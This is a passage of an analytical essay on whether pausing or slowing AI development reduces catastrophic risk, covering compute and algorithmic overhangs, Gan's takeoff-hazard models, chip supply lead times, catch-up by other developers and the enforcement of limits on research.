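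Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He adds that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. In the paper, he warns that other factors matter to an overall judgement and that the results do not by themselves support any particular policy. He had planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk but left it for future work. The critic answers that the more complicated models still recommend launching at high levels of risk.

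Carlsmith reaches a different conclusion. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably slow AI development a good deal, though he accepts that this would postpone benefits to people alive today and protection against other existential risks. He calculates that reducing risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year can be enough to justify delay.

The figures above give a similar range. Someone who counts only existential risk, and puts the background risk at 0.1 percent a year, should accept a delay if each year of it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Someone who also counts every death that superintelligence might prevent would need a reduction of up to about 0.8 points a year.

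At the rate of learning in Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start would reduce a 5 percent risk by about 3 percentage points, easily enough to meet either standard. It would reduce a 1 percent risk by about 0.6 points, which would meet the first standard but fall slightly short of the second. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the pause would reduce a 5 percent risk by about 0.4 points, which would also meet only the first standard.

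## How chips that pile up during a delay speed up what follows

So far, the pauses in Gan's scenario have relied on the convenient assumption that a company's computing power stays constant while it waits. In practice, factories would probably keep making AI chips and companies would keep installing them. A company that paused for a year would then resume with more chips than it had when it stopped, and could pass through the next levels of capability faster than it would have without the pause. This build-up of chips is called a compute overhang.

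Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used a similar term, "hardware overhang", for a different problem, in which chips exist before anybody has written software that uses them well. Once written, that software could immediately run very fast or in many copies. This could happen even if nobody paused AI development, whereas a compute overhang in the newer sense is a side effect of holding development back.

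Opponents of a pause used this argument in the debate after the 2023 open letter. They expected a temporary pause to end in an unusually fast takeoff, which would leave researchers little time with each new model and governments little time to respond. Some supporters of regulation agreed that pausing and then removing every limit would make a fast takeoff more likely. But they said nobody was proposing this, because the pause was meant to last until permanent international rules could replace it.

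AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues in *Cruxes for overhang* that limiting the size of training runs leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions are met. First, the limit has to end suddenly or companies have to find a way around it. Second, progress then has to catch up most of the way to where it would have been. The argument does not apply to some ways of slowing AI, such as making chips more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas.

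### Resuming or catching up

AI Impacts compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, and in the other, it quickly catches up with where it would have been without the pause.

Suppose the best models normally gain 14 points a year on some index of capability, and a pause lasts two years. When the pause ends, the best model is 28 points behind where it would have been. If there is no overhang, progress resumes at its old rate and the best model stays 28 points behind. If there is an overhang and progress catches up fully, the best model gains those 28 points almost at once. The pause then delays dangerous AI very little, unless it would have arrived during the pause.

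The answer also matters to a company that pauses alone. If its progress resumes at the old rate, its lead permanently shrinks by the length of the pause. If it can catch up to where it would have been, it regains most of its lead.

AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models but does not claim to know where. One way to think about it is to ask how good an AI system trained in 2018 with as much computing power as GPT-4 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, chips are most of what matters and catching up is easy, but if it would have been much worse, a company needs more than chips to catch up.

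A company may not be able to catch up fully. Developers learn from each training run, so a very large run probably goes better if they did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. New models also lead to further progress because they help with research, bring in revenue, attract investors and talented staff, and produce useful data. A company that has not built a new model for two years has missed these benefits, and extra chips replace only some of them.

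### A 12-month pause while chips accumulate

Gan's scenario for the takeoff period can illustrate cases between the two models. The figures below come from applying his equations to a pause during which chips keep accumulating, and are not Gan's own.

The company pauses at the start of the takeoff period, and its computing power keeps doubling every six months. It uses 5 percent of that power for safety research throughout, and the rest serves customers during the pause. When the pause ends, the company goes back to using half of its computing power for capability research, as it would have without a pause.

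Computing power quadruples each year. In the scenario, quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research, so the company's research capacity doubles each year. At full speed, the takeoff takes 18 months and involves as much research as 31.7 months at the starting capacity. That figure already accounts for the help researchers get from better models at each level.

After the pause, the same amount of research remains to be done, but capacity starts at twice its original level and keeps growing. The takeoff period then lasts T months, where

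2 × (12/ln 2) × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 31.7.

This gives a T of about 11.2 months. Including the 12-month pause, development takes 23.2 months and ends 5.2 months late, the same delay Gan reports. Extra chips make up for a little over half of the pause. They cannot make up for all of it, because the company still has to do the research it put off.

The extra time that the pause gives safety researchers therefore shrinks as capability rises. They gain 12 months before capability starts to rise, but are only 6.1 months ahead by the halfway point and 5.2 by the end. The upper half of the capability range, where three quarters of the danger lies, takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

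With the pause, the probability of catastrophe is about 52 percent. It would be 75 percent without a pause, and 40 percent if the number of chips had stayed constant during the pause. The overhang therefore cancels about a third of the pause's benefit, or 12 of the 35 percentage points.

At full speed, the cumulative hazard of 1.39 comes equally from step hazard and state hazard. The pause reduces the step hazard from 0.69 to 0.42, because researchers know more about safety when the company takes each step. It reduces the state hazard more, to 0.31, including the danger during the pause. The speed that worries people about an overhang also shortens their exposure, because the company spends less time with each of the later models.

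This effect can make a pause worthwhile even if safety research achieves nothing in the scenario. Under that assumption, Gan calculates that a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard while the company waits, but later removes 0.20 because the company passes more quickly through the levels where its models are most dangerous to keep. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause begins after month 12.8, the danger of waiting with a more capable model outweighs the later reduction.

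The figure of 52 percent depends on several assumptions that could be wrong. The calculation assumes that safety research stays as productive as ever, even when researchers spend a year with the same models. It also ties the speed of that research to its share of the chips rather than the number it receives, so four times as many chips do not help safety researchers. If they did, the risk would be lower. The calculation leaves out any better methods that accumulate during the pause, which would make development faster still. Above all, it assumes that a gain in capability is no more dangerous when it comes faster.

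The company also does not have to use its new chips for capability research. After a year it has four times as many chips, so one eighth of them can do the work that half did before. If the company used only that share from then on, it would follow the original 18-month path a year late. The risk would be 40 percent, the same as if the chips had never accumulated.

### When faster steps outweigh the extra knowledge

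People who worry about an overhang usually think that speed itself is dangerous, meaning that the speed sensitivity b is above zero. A simple calculation gives the value of b above which the overhang makes each step more dangerous than it would have been without a pause.

Suppose the company reaches some level of capability d months later than it would have at full speed. Researchers have then had d more months to learn, which multiplies the step hazard by e^(−md), where m is the monthly growth in safety knowledge. The company's research capacity has also grown for d more months at a rate g, so the company passes through that level e^(gd) times as fast. With a speed sensitivity of b, the extra speed multiplies the step hazard by e^(bgd).

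Together these effects multiply it by

e^((bg − m)d).

The pause makes the step safer if bg is less than m, that is, if b is less than m/g. In the scenario, m is 0.086 and research capacity doubles every 12 months, which makes g 0.058, so the break-even value of b is about 1.5. This value does not depend on the length of the delay, so it is the same at every level of capability.

The table gives the step hazard after the 12-month pause as a percentage of the hazard at the same level without a pause.

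| Level of capability | Extra months of safety research | Pace compared with no pause | Step hazard if b is 0 | If b is 1 | If b is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.0 | 2.00 times | 36% | 71% | 142% |
| Halfway | 6.1 | 1.42 times | 59% | 84% | 119% |
| End | 5.2 | 1.35 times | 64% | 86% | 117% |

A value of 1.5 for b is high. It means passing through a level twice as fast makes the gain about 2.8 times as dangerous. If b is 1, the pause still makes every step safer.

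But the break-even value is only as reliable as the judgements and assumptions behind it. If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, the value would fall to about 0.75. It would also fall to about 0.75 if research speed rose in proportion to computing power, because four times as many chips would then make research four times as fast. If computing power doubled every 12 months instead of every six, the value would rise to about 3.

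In the scenario, computing power would grow 64-fold during a longer pause of three years, which would shorten the takeoff period after it from 18 months to 3.6 months. The company would pass through the upper half of the capability range in about three and a half weeks. The next table gives the probability of catastrophe for the whole takeoff period, including the pause.

| Speed sensitivity b | No pause | 12-month pause | 36-month pause |
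|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 52% | 14% |
| 1 | 75% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 | 75% | 68% | 76% |

If b is 2, the 12-month pause makes every step more dangerous but still reduces the total risk, again because people spend less time with the most capable models. The three-year pause slightly increases the total risk because the steps after it come so fast. If b is 0 or 1, the longer pause is far better than the shorter one. These figures make the longer pause look better than it is, because they assume that researchers with no new models to study learn as much in the third year as in the first.

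Supporters of a pause reply that an overhang matters most if companies use it up much faster than the takeoff would have gone anyway. People who value time with powerful models often expect only a year or two of it even without a pause. A pause would take away much of that time only if companies could then use up the overhang within months. Supporters doubt that companies could act so quickly, because many parts of the work have to happen in sequence.

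In the scenario, a 12-month pause makes researchers lose about three and a half weeks with models in the upper half of the capability range, but they gain six months before that. They would know less about safety at the end of the takeoff period only if a month in the upper half taught them more than about seven times as much as an earlier month. AI Impacts considers time more valuable near the end, when researchers have better models and a clearer idea of what dangerous AI looks like. It is hard to say whether that time is seven times as valuable, but in Gan's own variation on the scenario, safety research becomes only three times as productive.

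A pause also has the more direct benefit of delaying any dangerous AI that would otherwise have arrived during it. Supporters of a pause therefore call the overhang a second-order effect. It can still be the larger effect, as the three-year pause with a b of 2 shows, but anyone who claims this needs to give a reason.

### Has this happened with other technologies?

If overhangs are a normal result of holding a technology back, there should be examples from before AI. Jeffrey Heninger (2023) looked for them in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, written for AI Impacts. He begins with an imaginary five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities, after which every restriction disappears. Many technologies depend on an important input, as AI does on chips. Vehicles need engines, for instance, and large structures need steel. He asked whether progress in any such technology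 had ever stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, while the input kept improving, and had then rapidly returned to its old trend.

Heninger used 21 case studies of sudden technological progress from AI Impacts and a Santa Fe Institute database with 135 entries, most of which track the cost and production of a technology over time. He went through several hundred graphs looking for a steady trend, a pause and then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he tried to establish its cause. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

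The closest match was the land speed record, which stood from 1939 to 1947 as the Second World War shifted industry to other work. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but they did not quite return to their prewar trend, and another pause followed.

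Some other technologies also slowed and then sped up, but nothing from outside had held them back. The capacity of optical cables stalled because one new generation needed three technical changes at once, where most had needed only one, and it later caught up with its earlier trend. Particle accelerators went through slow and fast periods as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them.

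The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, which gives an example of a ban that ended. Industrial methods improved a good deal in those years, so brewers and distillers might have been able to produce much more cheaply afterwards. Heninger could not find comparable prices from before and after, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

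His last comparison is with nuclear power, which was getting steadily cheaper in the United States in the 1960s until stricter safety rules helped to reverse the trend. Advocates say that looser rules could make plants about ten times cheaper to build, which would return costs to their 1960s level. They do not claim that costs would fall about a millionfold, as they would if they fully caught up with the old trend.

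Heninger concludes that an overhang is possible after a pause in AI development, but he thinks development is more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate.

The search is good evidence that overhangs are rare, but weaker evidence about what would happen if all the conditions for one were in place, since hardly any of the cases met them. The land speed record came closest. Something external stopped progress, engines kept improving because other buyers wanted them, and nothing prevented people from using those engines afterwards. A good deal of catching up followed. Record-breaking cars attracted very little money, so a more valuable technology might have caught up sooner. Whether an AI pause would resemble this case depends largely on who would buy chips while it lasted.

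### Would companies keep buying chips?

Makers of racing cars buy so few jet engines that their pause had no effect on engine development, but AI companies are among the largest buyers of graphics processors, the general type of chip used for AI, and practically the only users of some more specialised chips. Heninger therefore expects chips to improve more slowly during a pause. He also expects a ban to reduce enthusiasm for the technology. Investors could quickly move their money elsewhere, and students might choose other careers if they thought the ban would last more than a few years. Money could return soon after a ban ended, but lost talent would take longer to replace.

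Supporters of a pause made the same case more generally, arguing that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything AI progress requires, including chips, factories, power supplies and researchers. The chip shortage of 2023 seemed to support them. If manufacturers had been too cautious to build enough capacity during a boom, they would presumably build even less once their biggest customers stopped training new models.

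Opponents answered that the shortage had other explanations. Factories take a long time to build, and a dominant supplier can earn more by producing less. They also pointed out that people would still need chips to run existing models during a pause, perhaps more of them as businesses found new applications. If a pause applied only to the largest training runs, most other research would continue as well.

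This answer has become stronger since then, because recent proposals would deliberately keep chips in use. The simplest option from the AI Futures Project would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. They would keep earning revenue and so have a reason to keep buying chips. The group acknowledges that companies might also use the time to prepare data for later training, and that engineers would find ways to run models more efficiently. A pause designed to be affordable for companies therefore also allows a large overhang to build up.

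The further ahead companies plan, the longer a fall in demand would take to affect the supply of chips. Epoch AI has estimated these lead times from figures up to mid-2025. A company can buy up to $1 billion worth of chips in about half a year. A data centre costing about $3 billion takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. If total investment reached about $300 billion, manufacturers would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. There are exceptions, such as Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in 122 days.

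Because large data centres take years to build, most of those due to open during a 12-month pause will already be under construction when it starts. Their owners are unlikely to abandon them, so the chips would arrive much as they would have anyway. A five-year pause gives investors time to change their plans, and there may be far fewer new data centres by the end. Companies could not then make up the shortfall quickly.

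Epoch AI also expects investors to expand in stages, waiting to see what each round of spending earns before they commit to the next. During a pause, they could see how much existing models earn, but not whether customers would pay more for a better one. Some would probably hold back, though strong sales of existing models might persuade others to keep investing.

Even without a pause, the supply of chips may grow more slowly than Gan assumes. He bases his six-month doubling time on growth since the early 2010s in the computing power used to train individual models. Some of that growth came from companies devoting more of their chips to training, which does not increase the total number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing power grew by a factor of about 2.2 in the year to mid-2025, whereas Gan assumes that computing power quadruples each year. The figures are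 not directly comparable, because each dollar buys more computing power as chips improve, but a company's stock of computing power may well grow less than fourfold a year. Epoch AI also expects longer lead times to slow growth. At the mid-2025 growth rate, the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive around 2030, but with longer lead times it would arrive around 2035.

Slower growth in the number of chips makes a pause more useful. Suppose computing power in Gan's scenario doubles only once during the 12-month pause and then returns to its usual growth. Development after the pause takes 14.4 months instead of 11.2 and ends 8.4 months late. With a speed sensitivity of zero, the probability of catastrophe is about 46 percent, compared with 52 percent if chips keep accumulating at the usual rate during the pause and 40 percent if their number stays the same.

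### Would the limit end suddenly?

Chips that pile up do no harm as long as a limit prevents companies from using them to train more capable models. AI Impacts lists several ways such a limit could suddenly disappear. The limit might expire on a fixed date, a government might repeal it after a rival country's breakthrough, or a court might find it illegal. Companies might also evade it by moving abroad or hiding their training runs.

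Heninger thinks a temporary ban is unlikely to end suddenly and completely, because governments introduce rules more easily than they remove them. The coalition that won the ban will usually still exist when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it may have less money and influence. When a ban does end, some restrictions tend to remain, like the guidelines that outlasted the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Governments have since relaxed some of these guidelines, but the rules are still tighter than before the moratorium.

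This is reassuring about ordinary regulation within one country, but less so about an agreement between rival countries, because either side can break it and the accumulated chips make that more tempting. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to pause when one is six months behind the other. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the other's level. After two years of the pause, its larger stock of chips would cut this to 5.7 months, although neither country's AI had improved.

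The other country then has less time to discover the secret work and respond. It can compensate with closer monitoring, but monitoring costs money, and eventually the two countries are no longer willing to pay for enough of it. In Gan's example, that happens when the time needed to catch up falls below 6.9 months, which is almost 19 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last for almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth making.

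These dates depend on assumptions about what each country values, so they illustrate a mechanism rather than predict how long a real agreement would last. The mechanism is a serious problem for long pauses, such as the five-year pause the AI Futures Project proposes for the United States and China in its Plan A. The longer such a pause lasts, the more chips each side has ready if the other breaks the agreement, and the faster the race would then be.

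## How better methods that pile up during a delay change the picture

Better methods, like chips, can accumulate while large training runs are stopped. Researchers can keep looking for ways to get more out of each chip, and companies can apply them all at once when large runs resume. This build-up is called an algorithmic overhang.

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines it with the supply of chips as "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. If new methods halve the computing power a result requires, a company can train as though it had twice as many chips. These methods include better training data and algorithms, and Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of the gain.

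### From small experiments to one large run

During a pause on large runs, researchers would test new ideas on small models, keep the ones that helped and try them in combination. They could not find out how these ideas work in a much larger model until the first large run after the pause, which would test all of them together.

The combined gain from methods that pile up during a delay would probably be smaller than their separate results suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured several well-known improvements to language models one at a time and then together. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but the measured improvement from using them together was 7.9-fold.

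Some ideas also stop working in larger models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Others become useful only in larger models. Training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The first large model after a pause could therefore be much weaker or much stronger than its developers expected.

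### How fast methods improve

In the best-known measurement, a 2024 paper quoted by Carlsmith, Anson Ho and others estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency grows 2.8-fold each year. The estimate covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023, so it leaves out the later stages of training, which have since become more important.

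Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI gives the paper's main result as about sixfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold across different families of models. The Epoch AI article also offers a personal guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training together, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Amodei's guess in 2025 was about fourfold.

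The estimates differ so much partly because companies often keep secret how much computing power went into their models, which leaves few models to compare. With so little data, comparing a single pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computing power. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, it would increase by a factor of 244 million in a year.

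The highest estimates also measure something different. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that efficiency rose between 16-fold and 60-fold a year among models from 2023 to 2025. This measures how much less compute was needed each year to reach a level of capability that some model had already reached.

Catching up is easier than moving the frontier because a developer can learn from a model that already exists. In distillation, a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it copied and needed only 3 percent of the computing power. But somebody had to train the larger model first, and copying it does not produce a stronger one. The 60-fold figure is therefore relevant to how quickly others could match a frozen frontier,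 but it is little help in predicting how far the leading company would jump after a pause.

### The same run, a year later

Suppose a company pauses for a year and then repeats its last large training run with the same computing power but the best methods available by then. How much stronger would the new model be?

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If methods improve twofold a year, effective compute normally grows eightfold a year, or three doublings, one of which comes from better methods. If each doubling adds the same amount of capability, the new model is ahead of the old one by a third of a year's normal progress, or four months. That is about 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has been rising by 14 points a year.

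If methods improve tenfold a year, effective compute normally grows 40-fold a year, and better methods account for 62 percent of the doublings. The same run then gains about seven and a half months of normal progress, or 9 points. If methods improve fiftyfold a year, the highest rate in Epoch AI's range, the run gains about nine months.

The gain rises slowly with the rate because, at a higher rate, methods already account for more of the usual progress. The gain would be larger if training runs have recently grown more slowly than fourfold a year. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, so methods may have supplied most of the improvement.

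In practice the company would also have more chips. If both methods and chips kept improving at their usual rates during the pause, the first large run could deliver the whole missing year of progress in one step. But methods may improve more slowly when nobody can run large experiments.

### Does research slow down without large runs?

According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), restricting chips could slow AI considerably if new methods need more computing power, but would achieve much less if researchers can make large advances with the chips they have.

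Gundlach and colleagues studied past progress by comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced after 2017. They trained small versions of both at a range of sizes and measured how much computing power each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the Transformer to reach an easy standard and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run.

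Extrapolated to the size of 2023 training runs, the trend gives early Transformers a 352-fold advantage. A later change in how developers divided computing power between model size and training data added a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas may have come from these two older ones, which helped more as training runs grew.

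A pause on large runs would then slow algorithmic progress, because methods already in use would stop becoming more valuable and researchers would miss new ones that look unimpressive in small models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using slightly different figures for the same experiments, calculates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven if training runs had been fixed at a small size. Almost all of that slower progress would have come from the invention of the Transformer.

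The experiments are suggestive but not decisive. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusion requires extending the results across five orders of magnitude of computing power. The experiments also did not test improvements in data, which may depend less on large runs, so a company could make many of them during a pause. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning also works better at larger scales, but finds no conclusive evidence for this.

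DeepSeek-V3 gives some support to both sides. Its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, had limited access to advanced chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the model's final training run took about an eleventh of the chip-hours of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on less powerful chips. Better methods made up for much of the missing hardware. But the most important of those methods work best at large scale, and DeepSeek was still free to do a large run.

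A tighter limit would also cover the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A follow-up post to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in research computing power would make the takeoff six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. Gan assumes that research speed doubles when computing power quadruples, in which case a tenfold cut would slow research only about threefold. The AI Futures Project lists the effect of banning only the largest experiments as an open question.

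Automating AI research could also change how fast methods improve during a pause, because companies could try many more ideas, although each would still need testing. According to the Epoch AI article, a shortage of computing power will probably hold this research back, but there is roughly a 15 percent chance that efficiency could improve 100,000-fold in a single year once AI research is automated.

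### What stored methods do to the benefit of a pause

Gan's scenario can show how much depends on the research that continues during a pause. As before, the company pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period while its chips accumulate. Now suppose that its capability researchers keep working on small models and make some fraction of the progress they would have made without a pause. The first large run afterwards turns all of that progress into new capability at once. The figures are calculated with Gan's equations but are not his own, and they depend on the same judgements as the earlier figures.

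| Value of capability research during the pause | Capability after the first large run (from 0 to 1) | Delay to the end of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.2 months | 52% |
| Half the usual amount | 0.12 | 2.8 months | 62% |
| The usual amount | 0.29 | None | 73% |

Without a pause the probability is 75 percent, so research at half its usual value removes over two fifths of the benefit that remained after chips had piled up, and research at full value removes nearly all of it. In that case the company ends up where it would have been without the pause, and safety researchers have gained time only at the early, less dangerous levels of capability.

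With speed sensitivity set to zero in these figures, a sudden jump counts as no more dangerous than a year of gradual progress. In the last row, the pause would raise the total risk if gains made in the jump were more than about 2.4 times as dangerous as the same gains made gradually. But that row is an extreme case, because researchers in a pause would have neither large experiments nor better models to help them.

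### Others approach the frozen frontier

Better methods also help developers who don't join the pause. Suppose the leading company stops, and another developer has a tenth of its computing power. Once methods have become ten times as efficient, that developer can match the leader's last model. Carlsmith calculates that this would take a little over two years at the rate in the 2024 paper, and about four and a half years for a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

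| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to catch up with a tenth of the computing power | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| 2.8-fold | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the lowest rate from their experiments and earlier studies. The highest two are MIRI's range for catching up, and they may be the most relevant here because companies would probably keep selling access to their existing models during a pause. Others could then train on those models' answers, which would help them approach the frontier but not pass it. A developer who wanted to go further would be limited to the slower rates.

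Developers with few chips may also gain less from new methods than the averages imply. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency at very small scales may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, less than hardware improved over a similar period. This limit would slow a small group more than it would a government project with a tenth of a leading company's computing power.

The time also depends on whether methods spread. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), projected that developers cut off from better chips would stay only two to three years behind the frontier if new methods remained widely available. CNAS noted that some leading companies had begun to keep their methods secret, which could widen the gap. Carlsmith adds that methods would probably improve more slowly in a pause that reduced work on AI capabilities,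 unless automated research made up the difference.

During a pause, the danger per month rises as more developers catch up with the best model, even if that model gets no stronger. More people can then misuse a model of that strength or lose control of one. In Gan's scenario, the monthly danger would have to become dozens of times greater to cancel the benefit of waiting at the start of the takeoff period, but only about 70 percent greater at the halfway point. If a developer outside the pause builds a stronger model, that gain in capability also adds danger that the pause was meant to prevent.

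### Restricting the research itself

One response is to limit research as well as training runs. Many proposals set a computing-power threshold above which developers would have to report a training run, accept monitoring or possibly give it up (Barnett, 2025). A fixed threshold becomes less protective as methods improve. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 operations, about a hundredth the size of today's largest. The agreement's drafters assume that methods improve threefold a year, so a run under the cap could match today's models after about four years. They therefore want to ban research into better methods too, although they accept that such a ban would normally be a bad idea.

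Forethought thinks the case for this ban is weaker if most methods pay off only in large runs. At one doubling every 13 months, the same cap would hold for about seven years without any restriction on research. Regulators could also lower the cap as methods improved, which Carlsmith considers possible, but the cap would then cover more and more ordinary computing.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A takes almost the opposite approach. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and making AI companies more open about their work. Training runs would keep growing, from about 10^26 operations now to 10^32 in 2035, while governments held back improvements in methods. Forethought doubts that this would work, because a good idea becomes easier to notice as runs grow. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built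 one would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin. Waiting could also make a discovery more disruptive, since a method that triples efficiency today might improve it a hundredfold on a much larger run.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that limits on large experiments may not slow research enough. In that case, it suggests limiting total computing power instead, which would be easier to enforce. It also raises the possibility of steering research towards methods that work only at large scale. These methods would help licensed projects, whose runs regulators can see, but would be of little use to secret projects with few chips.

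Enforcement is the hardest part of any limit on research. Inspectors can look for the specialised chips and large supply of electricity that a big data centre needs. A small team with a new idea is much harder to find, although needing computing power to test the idea makes it somewhat easier to detect. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcement within one country, because governments already prohibit some research on chemical and biological weapons, and a serious threat of punishment deters most people. He is much less optimistic about verifying a ban abroad, pointing out that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite an international convention.

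Governments would need to watch researchers and their computers very closely to be confident that nobody anywhere was doing forbidden research. Carlsmith finds this surveillance "extremely scary in itself", even with AI tools designed to protect privacy, and worse than what monitoring chips would require. It could give whoever controlled it dangerous power over everyone else. Some supporters of a longer delay would restrict publication instead, as governments have done with nuclear weapons research. That would require less surveillance but make it harder for outsiders to check whether a company's systems are safe.

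Carlsmith guesses that a large group of countries could rely mainly on limits on computing power for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. He doubts they could do so for decades, because by then better methods might let a hidden project succeed with whatever chips it had. He also expects the first few years to be the most valuable for safety research, so a limit that eventually fails could still provide much of the benefit.

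## Which forms of delay keep the benefit

A government could slow AI development by stopping it for a year, by holding it to a lower speed throughout, or by letting companies advance only while they can show that the danger stays below some limit. These policies might delay highly advanced AI by the same amount, but they add the extra months at different levels of capability, which affects how much the delay reduces risk.

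### Where the extra months fall

The table compares these policies in Gan's scenario for the takeoff period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The 47 percent comes from Gan's paper on competing companies and the 65 percent from his paper on agreements between countries. The other figures follow from his equations. All the figures depend on the judgements behind the scenario.

| Policy | Halfway in capability | Time spent in the upper half | End of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
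|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Month 15.1 | 2.9 months | Month 18.0 | 75% |
| 12-month pause, then full speed | Month 21.2 | 2.1 months | Month 23.2 | 52% |
| 12-month pause, then the original pace | Month 27.1 | 2.9 months | Month 30.0 | 40% |
| Steady slowdown | Month 26.2 | 3.8 months | Month 30.0 | 47% |
| Limit on monthly hazard | Month 16.6 | 13.4 months | Month 30.0 | 65% |

A pause at the start adds time while the current model is still fairly safe to keep. Chips and better methods accumulate during the pause, so a company that then returns to full speed makes up more than half of the delay. A company that keeps to its original pace reaches every later capability level 12 months late.

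In the steady slowdown, the company uses 7.7 percent of its computing power for capability research instead of 50 percent. Eleven of the 12 extra months come in the lower half of the capability range, because the number of chips keeps growing and the same small share does more research each month. Unused research capacity also builds up, so if a court struck down the limit at the halfway point, the company could return to its old share and immediately move about 2.5 times as fast.

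A limit on monthly hazard, by contrast, causes most of its delay in the upper half of the capability range, where more than ten of the 12 extra months fall. It changes nothing for the first 13 months, because the early models are not dangerous enough to reach the limit. After that, the company slows just enough to stay at the limit and moves the spare computing power to safety research. Ending this policy suddenly would be especially disruptive. If it ended three quarters of the way through the capability range, the company would speed up more than sixfold, with models far more dangerous than those at the start.

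Of the four kinds of delay, the limit on monthly hazard gives researchers the most time with the most capable models, but it also leaves the highest risk. The company accumulates about 0.2 of hazard before it reaches the limit. Almost 17 months at the limit of 0.049 a month then add about 0.83. The total is a little over 1, which means a 65 percent probability of catastrophe. In the steady slowdown, researchers get most of their extra months before the dangerous models exist.

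This ranking depends on the assumption that powerful models are dangerous to keep. Gan also tests ten versions of how safety research works, and the effect of the limit on monthly hazard ranges from raising the probability of catastrophe by 24 percentage points to lowering it by 74. Late delay does well if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, which is the idea behind Bostrom's late pause, or if the danger continues after the takeoff period.

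If faster steps are more dangerous, the steady slowdown has an advantage that the table leaves out. At the end of the capability range, a company that slowed steadily is moving about 0.8 times as fast as it would have without a delay, while one that paused and then returned to full speed is moving 1.35 times as fast.

### Four options from the AI Futures Project

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to slow AI development at US companies. It recommended starting with the simplest and moving to more demanding rules as the government becomes able to enforce them.

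The simplest form of delay is a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The group sees this as a stopgap until training can resume under better rules.

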